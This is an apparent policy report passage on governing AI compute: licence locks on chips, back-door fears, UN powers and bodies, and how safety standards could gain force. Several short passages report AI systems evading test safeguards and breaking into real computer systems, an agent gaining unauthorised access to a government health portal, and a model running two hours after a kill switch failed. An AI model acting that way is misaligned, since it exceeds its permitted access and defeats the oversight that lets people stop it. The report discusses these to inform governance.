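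This looks like the best compromise available, though it strongly favours the rules already in force. A compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and any major power could block the change. Smaller states would have little say unless they held one approval as a group, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

Holders can lose keys as well as misuse them. If five of seven key holders must sign and an attacker destroys three key shares, nobody can ever renew a licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys also limits the damage from a theft.

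Sharing the licence key would achieve little if one company still controlled the firmware. Nvidia signs the H100's firmware, so the US government could order the company to produce a version without the licence check and install it only in American data centres. The states would also have to control firmware updates jointly, or have the public keys built permanently into the circuits.

A state that can make its own chips could still leave the arrangement by producing new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but note that doing so would take time and give the other states a chance to react. Ansari calls joint control over training runs speculative. No prototype exists, and designers have not decided what should happen when a signatory fails to reply.

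### Back doors and trust in the exporter

In the summer of 2025, soon after the United States lifted restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, a hidden means of access (PC Gamer, *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. It also asked whether location-tracking features could act as back doors into secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

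Nvidia denied the accusations. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025).

The denial is plausible, but it cannot fully reassure a foreign buyer. If Petrie is right about the H100, Nvidia could add a licence check later through a firmware update. Chinese owners could refuse the update, but they would then miss security fixes.

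Reber's warning about hackers has a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a back door for law enforcement. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The center fears that attackers could use a lock in AI chips to disable hospitals and infrastructure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that an AI system acting against its developers' intentions could use an off switch to shut down other AI systems.

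Expiring licences avoid part of this problem, because a thief with the signing key could unlock chips but not order them to stop. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to disable the issuer for longer than the licences last, or find a flaw in the lock itself. With security blocks, flaws in the lock are the bigger worry. A few faulty blocks can spoil a chip's calculations, which makes the design hard to cheat but also means that one mistake in the blocks could disable a whole generation of chips.

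Any lock that needs new hardware would leave out older chips. If the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 kept growing 2.6-fold a year, and locked chips went on sale two years later, about 135 million H100-equivalents without locks would already exist. Locked chips would eventually outnumber these, but a state could keep enough old ones for a frontier project. A licensing system would therefore still need the registry and the inspectors.

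Foreign customers who might distrust a chip that reports its location have even more reason to avoid one that another government can switch off. A treaty that also covered Chinese chips would leave them fewer alternatives, but each side would still suspect the other's factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design and taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, and if it had altered 10,000, they would almost certainly pick one. They would then have to recognise the alteration, which is harder if someone has hidden the flaw in the published design.

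Aarne and Petrie's alternative is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither side could then secretly unlock its own chips. But either side could lock the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output, so the design would prevent cheating on the treaty better than it would prevent one side from coercing the other.

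### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track AI chips, but not to disable them. One clause bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip outside an approved area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes this clause in *The Chip Security Act* but overstates it by saying that the bill forbids kill switches. Nvidia could still add such a feature voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law. The Senate's version also required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out.

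Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill will need to specify who issues the licences, how long they last and whether chips inside the United States need them too.

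If Foster's bill covered only exports, it would confirm what China's regulator suspected in 2025. A law that also covered American data centres would be a better basis for a treaty, because Nvidia would have to build and test the locks at home. Congress would still have to let other governments share control of the locks, which would be much harder.

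## What authority does the United Nations have, and what has it done so far?

The United Nations has no general power to regulate companies or make laws for its members, and what it could do about compute depends on which part of it acts. It would still be an obvious place to put shared control over AI chips if governments ever agreed to that, because it has 193 member states and long experience of running technical organisations.

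### What each part of the UN can do

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss almost anything and recommend action, but its recommendations do not bind states, so a resolution telling them to register their AI chips would only be advice. Its firm powers are over the UN itself, where it sets the budget, decides what each member must pay, and can create new bodies. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states voting, and important ones need two-thirds.

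The Assembly can also sponsor a treaty, by calling a conference or by adopting a text itself. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where negotiators needed consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But adoption only opens a treaty for signature.

The Security Council has 15 members and can bind every state in the UN. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council has read "threat" broadly, applying it in 2014 to an Ebola outbreak. It has also imposed general duties on all states, as in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires them to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. In 1991 the Council sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its chemical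 and biological weapons. Given these precedents, the Council could probably order every state to register AI chips and admit inspectors, though some lawyers object to 15 states making general law for the rest.

A resolution of this kind needs nine votes in the Security Council, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. The United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, could therefore each block inspections of their own data centres. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on imposing measures under Chapter VII.

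Bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets. They have only the powers their founding statutes and later agreements give them. The IAEA's statute concerns atomic energy, so its inspectors could not enter a data centre just because the General Assembly asked them to.

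### How states could found a compute agency

| Route | Who must agree | Can one permanent member veto it? | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The General Assembly creates a UN office | A majority of the states voting, or two-thirds | No | Nobody, since the office would work by invitation |
| States adopt a new treaty, in the Assembly or at a conference | The negotiating states, then each state that ratifies | No, but it can stay out | States that ratify |
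| The IAEA's members widen its statute | Two-thirds of the members voting, then ratification by two-thirds of all members | No | All IAEA members that do not withdraw |
| The Security Council passes a resolution | Nine of its 15 members | Yes | Every UN member |
| States amend the UN Charter | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones | Yes | Every UN member |

A veto can block only the last two routes. On the others, a powerful state can achieve much the same result by refusing to join. At a conference called by the General Assembly in 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A compute treaty without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

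The veto can also block punishment for violations. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its nuclear commitments, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. A compute agency that relied on the Council to punish violations would have the same weakness. To avoid it, the agency's treaty would need penalties that members could apply without the Council, such as the denial of chips that Belfield proposes.

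The UN has recognised Beijing as China's only representative since 1971, so under any of these routes Taiwan would need a separate arrangement like the one it has with the IAEA.

### What the UN has built since 2023

So far the UN has used only the Assembly's power to recommend and to create bodies. In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which was funded by voluntary contributions and had no powers. The advisory body published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that this report moved the UN's discussion from principles to institutions. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, among other things. It also considered an agency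 that could verify and enforce rules, and advised against founding one yet, but said that states might need one if the risks became more serious.

All 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact later that year (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The compact is a set of political commitments rather than a treaty. States promised to cooperate more on AI and to give more help to countries with little capacity of their own. The compact did not fund inspections or limit chips or training runs.

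In August 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the advisory body had recommended. The panel is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board, which wrote the 2025 brief on verification. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the research on AI each year. The resolution bars them from prescribing policy and excludes military AI from their mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against. The UN can therefore start an AI body without American approval, though this one requires nothing of the United States.

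The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. These are mainly effects of AI in use. In September the panel published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, which is closer to the concerns behind compute governance. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the secretary-general encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. The panel depends on this voluntary help because it cannot make a company disclose how much compute it used.

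The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and other groups. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reviews the 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published afterwards. Protecting children is one of the summary's recurring themes. The summary records where views converged, but it does not commit any government to anything. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" at a second session in New York in May 2027.

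States will have few chances to strengthen these bodies. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, told Stokel-Walker that the only time to review both mandates will be in 2027 or 2028. Any member state can still propose a separate General Assembly resolution at any time, as the United States and China have both done on AI.

The ITU launched the newest body, the AI for Good Global Commission, around the Geneva meetings. Its mandate is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but nobody from the American or Chinese governments. Academics and civil society groups have protested at being excluded. The commission is voluntary,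 cannot make rules and has no mandate to track chips, though Nvidia would be one of the most important companies in any chip registry. The ITU modelled the commission on its Broadband Commission of 2010. After 15 years of that body's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline.

None of these bodies could pay for a large inspectorate. The UN's whole regular budget for 2026, about $3.45 billion, would buy only about 110,000 H100s. A basic checking system, with landmark servers and 1,000 H100s for re-running samples of training, would cost about $44 million in the first year, before staff and power. The Assembly could divide that cost among the member states without much strain. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of any right to see the chips.

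### The makers of AI and the UN

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argues that all the UN's substantive work deals with the demand side of AI. UN bodies discuss how people should use AI and how it affects societies, but they have no staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. The record since 2023 largely supports his argument. The Scientific Advisory Board has written about how to verify compute, and the ITU has standards for testing models, but neither gives the UN access to a frontier company.

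Meanwhile, national governments have been making the decisions. Accascina describes how an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone in 2026. Two weeks later, the US Commerce Department let about a hundred institutions, all American, use it. European officials complained about depending on Washington, but no international body took part in the decision. Accascina fears that such arrangements will become fixed, because governments find it easier to extend an existing system than to build a new one.

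Accascina proposes a small UN evaluation unit, assembled from existing facilities such as the UN's International Computing Centre. AI companies already let British and American government institutes test their models before release, and the unit would ask for similar access on behalf of the other 191 states. It could begin without a treaty, and no permanent member could veto it. But companies could refuse access, and the US government might use the same export controls to stop them from granting it. The unit would also learn only about the models that companies chose to submit, not about hidden chips or unreported training runs.

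Accascina answers the objection that the United States and China would never open their laboratories by arguing that international nuclear inspections looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The comparison is a good reason not to treat today's refusals as permanent. It is weaker evidence that a UN unit could change them, because by Accascina's own account the IAEA was created after both superpowers decided they preferred to see what the other was doing.

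### The Finland–Norway call

In September 2026, a group of governments asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the joint appeal at UN headquarters on 21 September, after reports that AI systems had evaded test safeguards and broken into real computer systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

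Accounts differ on who signed the appeal. The Finnish president's page lists 22 signatories on the day of the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remained open to others. France is not on the Finnish list, and the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* describes it as a non-signatory.

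France has since endorsed similar aims through work outside the UN. In November the Élysée, President Macron's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and a Security Council meeting of 23 September as groundwork. The participants promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Dutch government published the same text on Government.nl as a diplomatic statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

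Which states did not sign matters more than the exact number that did. None of the Security Council's five permanent members is on the Finnish list, so the appeal did not make a Council decision, the only route that could bind every state, any more likely. Of the four governments whose consent a factory-based registry would need first, only the Netherlands signed. Most of the other signatories are middle powers, which could help write a treaty and would be subject to it, but control little of the compute it would govern.

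The signatories only ask states to explore an institution, although the Straits Times describes their appeal as a call for binding international oversight. The appeal founds no agency, sets no thresholds and creates no compulsory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also does not mention chips, data centres or training compute. Its trigger is what a model can do, which evaluators cannot yet measure reliably. A meeting of states would not by itself stop a training run.

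Støre has compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is a much stronger model than the text requires, because it sends inspectors into nuclear sites under binding agreements. The word "verification" leaves room for checks on compute, but negotiators would have to decide whether to include them. A group that includes Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates may not agree on what inspectors should be allowed to do.

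### Singapore's framework convention

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a legal form for such an institution when he asked states, in a speech to the General Assembly, to explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also said the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for AI, and named the ITU and the IAEA as examples. President Erdoğan of Türkiye made a similar appeal for a common legal framework.

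Singapore has offered an idea rather than a draft treaty. Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Singapore is not asking for a pause, which Balakrishnan thinks is unachievable because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. A later protocol could apply Balakrishnan's principles to compute, for instance by requiring states to report large training runs, but the speech does not commit Singapore to that.

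A convention could also cover more than safety. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that states cooperate on spreading AI's benefits and income as well as on managing its risks. This broader scope could attract countries that have no frontier companies to regulate.

The drawback is that this approach is slow. The UN's climate convention opened for signature in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions targets, agreed in Kyoto, did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. An AI convention that moved twice as fast would still take more than six years to produce an enforceable limit. By then, even at the threefold yearly fall in required compute, a hidden project would need only about a hundred chips to do what takes 100,000 today. Singapore's proposal would work best if the convention and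 its first protocol on compute opened for signature together.

### Speed and legitimacy

Some UN officials doubt that the organization can produce binding rules. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the Geneva summit in July that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The UN took almost three years to go from setting up its advisory body to holding the first Global Dialogue.

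In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the Finnish and Norwegian appeal because a world agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He says the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing law, including laws against computer intrusion, and by threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This is a strong argument for enforcing existing law at once, but such enforcement would not replace a treaty, because neither Brussels nor Washington can prosecute a secret project run by another government.

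A treaty on compute could be adopted without the agreement of all 193 UN member states. UN diplomats usually seek consensus, but they are not legally required to reach it, and supporters of the test-ban treaty got around it with a vote. Compute is also so concentrated that a handful of ratifications could bring most of it under a treaty. The main difficulty is that the few states whose participation is essential are among those least willing to accept UN authority. Oweke calls winning over the US government and its allies "an extremely uphill task".

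The case for the UN is that it includes countries other forums leave out. The advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, argues that the UN has a legitimacy other forums lack because it brings in every state on formally equal terms. It concedes that the same breadth makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every state will accept. Equal votes also do not give states equal influence. Nighat Dad, a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

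Legitimacy is especially useful for a compute treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid most countries to build what the leading ones already have, and would give them no vote on the rules. Those governments would have little reason to report smuggled chips or let inspectors search a suspicious warehouse, and people who wanted to hide a project would take it to those countries. The governments would be more likely to cooperate with a treaty they had helped to write.

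The UN could also take on narrower tasks. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks it should leave national governments to do what they can handle and concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. For compute, the UN might collect national reports on large training runs while the states with most of the chips negotiate inspections among themselves. Those states could then bring the resulting treaty to the General Assembly, where other states could demand changes before adopting it. This would give every country a say, but it could also reopen any deal the United States and China had made.

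## Who would write the safety standards, and what would make them bind?

Finland and Norway want states to explore an institution that would set safety standards for frontier AI, but governments have not agreed on what those standards should contain. Several organisations already write AI standards, most of which are voluntary. Aviation and banking show how international standards can gain force without a world authority to punish those who ignore them.

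### What a standard would specify

A safety standard for frontier AI would have to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, the evidence a developer must supply, security for model weights, incident reports and the conditions for stopping.

Tests are hard to specify because a model's score depends on how testers run it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't do it, while a tester who allows 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed. The standard therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how hard testers must try to draw out its abilities. National AI institutes agreed their first joint guidance on such matters in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*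 (2026). (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers describe their training procedure, data and hardware to the regulator before training starts. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess the risks, and the regulator would check that the run took place on the declared hardware.

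A standard for securing model weights has to specify which attackers the developer must keep out. Stopping a criminal gang takes much less security than stopping a foreign intelligence service, so a duty to have "adequate security" means little by itself.

Incident rules need a definition and a deadline. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supports a duty to give affected organisations prompt written notice of such break-ins. That duty would still need a specific time limit in place of "prompt". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and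 five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The conditions for stopping are the least developed part. Lehane wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but names no test result that would trigger either. A usable rule would tie a result to an action. For example, if a model escaped from a sealed test environment more than once in 1,000 attempts, the developer would halt training until it had fixed the cause and an outside tester had repeated the test. The standard should also cover the means of stopping a model. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for over two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

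A compute treaty would need standards for measurement as well. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training compute either from their hardware records or from the design of the model. For a typical language model, the design gives

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the hardware records for the same run implied twice as much, an inspector would have something to investigate.

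### Standards, laws and certificates

A technical standard is a document in which experts in a recognised body agree how to do something. Nobody has to follow it. A legal rule is a duty that a state imposes and can punish people for breaking. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular company, product or regulator meets a standard.

Governments often make standards binding by citing them in law. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) describes a softer version in the EU's AI Act. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. It may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

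Customers can also enforce a standard by demanding certificates from their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work well for AI, because the customers are spread across every industry and few are large enough to put pressure on a frontier company. People may also read too much into a certificate. Companies have begun to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but certification covers a company's procedures and does not show that any particular model is safe.

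Australia plans to go straight to legal duties. In November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier companies to secure their models, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and would propose a new regulator to enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no thresholds or start date.

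### Who writes standards now

The main writers differ in who decides and in how long they take.

| Writer | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Member states, with companies helping to draft | About two months to approve most technical texts, after drafting that can take years |
| ISO and IEC, the two general standards organisations | National standards bodies, with one vote per country | 18 to 36 months |
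| Network of national AI institutes | Its ten members, by agreement | 20 months from founding to first full guidance |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and member states approved it | About ten months |
| AI companies | Each company, for its own safety framework | As long as the company likes |

The ITU has concentrated on building AI into telecommunications networks, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, and has so far played little part in frontier safety.

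ISO and IEC work on AI through a joint committee, SC 42, which had 45 voting countries and 25 observers when Roberts and Ziosi wrote. It has issued general standards on managing AI and its risks, and is now moving closer to frontier safety. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation by NIST, the US standards agency, lists projects on a common format for incident reports, schemes for certifying AI, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In April 2026 the committee also took up Singapore's proposal for a standard on testing generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). None of the projects on NIST's list deals with training compute or chip records.

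This process is too slow to set any number that depends on the state of the technology. If required compute falls tenfold each year, as Ho's best guess has it, a FLOP threshold chosen at the start of a 36-month project would be a thousand times too high when the standard came out. SC 42 could still define how to count FLOP, and a faster body could set the limit.

The network of AI institutes, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has more relevant expertise. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), the network's guidance, covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It doesn't cover weight security, incident reports or stopping. The network plans to work next on AI agents,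 which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is the most complete text in force. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risk assessment, security and incident reports. The code's documentation form also has a space for developers to record their training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are legally binding, so a company that refuses to sign must show that it complies another way.

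Companies have mostly written their own rules. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. That may be changing, as an American committee began work in June 2026 on a national standard for managing frontier risks (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

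The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency must approve its rules. The planned authority would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said how it would enforce anything. It could write useful standards quickly, but a company that disliked them could probably leave.

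### How aviation standards gained force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Its council of 36 states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a new standard takes effect after a few months unless a majority of all members object. A state that cannot or will not meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. This opt-out procedure is much faster than having 193 parliaments ratify every change.

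ICAO audits the national authorities that supervise airlines, rather than inspecting each airline. It checks whether a state has suitable laws, qualified inspectors and a working licensing system. It publishes each state's level of compliance but has no power to ground an aircraft.

That power belongs to the states where airlines want to land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO standards, and can restrict the airlines of countries that don't. According to Trager and colleagues, China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum, and the EU has similar rules. An airline that wants to fly to the large markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

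In 2015, for example, ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and later that year the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from opening routes to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

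States that fall short can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained officials there, and three other countries donated courses.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of the fall, so the figures do not show how much the audits contributed. The Thai case is better evidence for the audits, because the government changed its supervision under direct pressure from them.

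### How a list can move banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Assessors from other countries visit each state, examine its laws and judge whether they work by checking for 11 intended outcomes, one of which is that the authorities confiscate criminals' money.

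The FATF publishes two lists. States on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them on a timetable. For states on the "black list", the FATF calls on its members to apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. Banks read both lists, and a bank dealing with a grey-listed country may ask for more documents, charge more or turn the business away, because its own regulator could punish it for handling dirty money.

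Pakistan joined the grey list in 2018 and left it in 2022, after completing 34 agreed actions. Across all assessed countries, compliance with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to figures that Trager and colleagues cite. That is an impressive record for rules with no legal force, but the figures measure whether states adopted the right laws and institutions, not whether money laundering fell.

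The FATF started with a small group of rich countries and later extended its standards to most of the world. Countries outside the group had little say over rules that their banks could not realistically ignore. An AI body built the same way could start quickly but would face the complaints about legitimacy that led states to seek a role for the UN.

### Certifying national AI regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, based on these models, that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need to license training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Its regulator would also have to be able to enforce those licences.

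Members would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them, much as the United States already does to China for other reasons. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country must write these trade limits into its own law to be certified. States usually leave punishing a violator to others because it is costly. Here the penalty would apply automatically unless members acted together to prevent it.

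Imagine a country called Arden, whose largest cloud company rents out 20,000 H100s. Arden has enacted all the required laws, so its laws pass the audit, but its enforcement fails. When the auditors visit Arden's regulator and compare its licence files with the cloud company's reports on its customers, they find six training runs above 10^24 FLOP in the reports but files on only four. None of the regulator's five employees can run a capability test.

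The organisation publishes the result and gives Arden 90 days to fix the problem. It also offers to have its own staff monitor the cloud company, a service that Trager and colleagues suggest for countries too small to build an expert agency. If Arden accepts and investigates the two missing runs, it keeps its certificate.

Suppose Arden refuses, because the cloud company has friends in the government. The organisation withdraws the certificate, and the members' trade laws take effect. Chipmakers stop deliveries. Developers who trained models in Arden can no longer sell them in the main markets, so they move to data centres elsewhere. The cloud company now has a strong reason to ask for a better regulator, as Thailand's airlines did.

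The 90-day grace period is a weakness in this scenario, because 20,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, three times the compute used to train GPT-4. The organisation would therefore need the power to suspend large runs immediately after a failed audit. A trade ban would also leave Arden with the chips it already had, and if someone published the weights of a model trained there, the ban could not reverse the release.

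Imports made with the help of AI are harder to police than aircraft, which have to land somewhere. A customs officer looking at a machine part can't tell which AI model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, where each seller documents the wood's origin because one plank looks like another. AI products would need similar records, though they acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Withholding chips would probably be a more effective penalty than restricting imports.

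The strength of the threat also depends on who fails the audit. Other members could do without Arden's cloud company, but few would cut themselves off from American AI. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, since no country wants to lose its flights to the United States.

Many countries would fail to meet the standards at first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led organisation with some Western contributors, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that only six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A new organisation would need a transition period and a large training budget to avoid expelling most of its members at the start.

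### Can evaluators measure what the standards require?

A certificate means little if the tests behind it are unreliable. NIST's AI centre says many evaluations do not state precisely what they measure or whether the measurement is valid. In its 2026 presentation, NIST listed test datasets and certification methods among the topics that need more scientific work before standardisation. Developers also update models often, so a certificate for one version may soon be out of date.

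Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work. Slow, formal bodies such as ISO would standardise settled matters, such as how a company should manage risk, while AI institutes and industry groups would write detailed test specifications and revise them often. They base this on 50 interviews about fairness in language models. Countries' values and laws probably differ more on fairness than on bioweapons, but the slowness of formal bodies is the same problem for both.

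This answer works well for the parts of a standard that do not depend on capability tests. An auditor can already check whether a company reported a break-in within five days and who has access to its model weights. It works less well for the decision to stop, which still depends on a disputed measurement. Until the tests improve, standards would have to base that decision on compute thresholds or require developers to halt when the evidence is unclear.

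### Would the largest companies write their own rules?

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that employees of large technology companies can spend 80 hours a week on standards, while experts from civil society struggle to find five. The rule of one vote per country offers limited protection against corporate influence, because a multinational company can place its staff on several national committees. Delegates from poorer countries often abstain.

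The same concern is stronger for the planned industry authority, because it would decide which models count as frontier models. Li Jia (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that some in the industry fear the authority will shut out competitors, especially developers who publish their weights. Fladgate reports that when Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that this could look like "moat digging".

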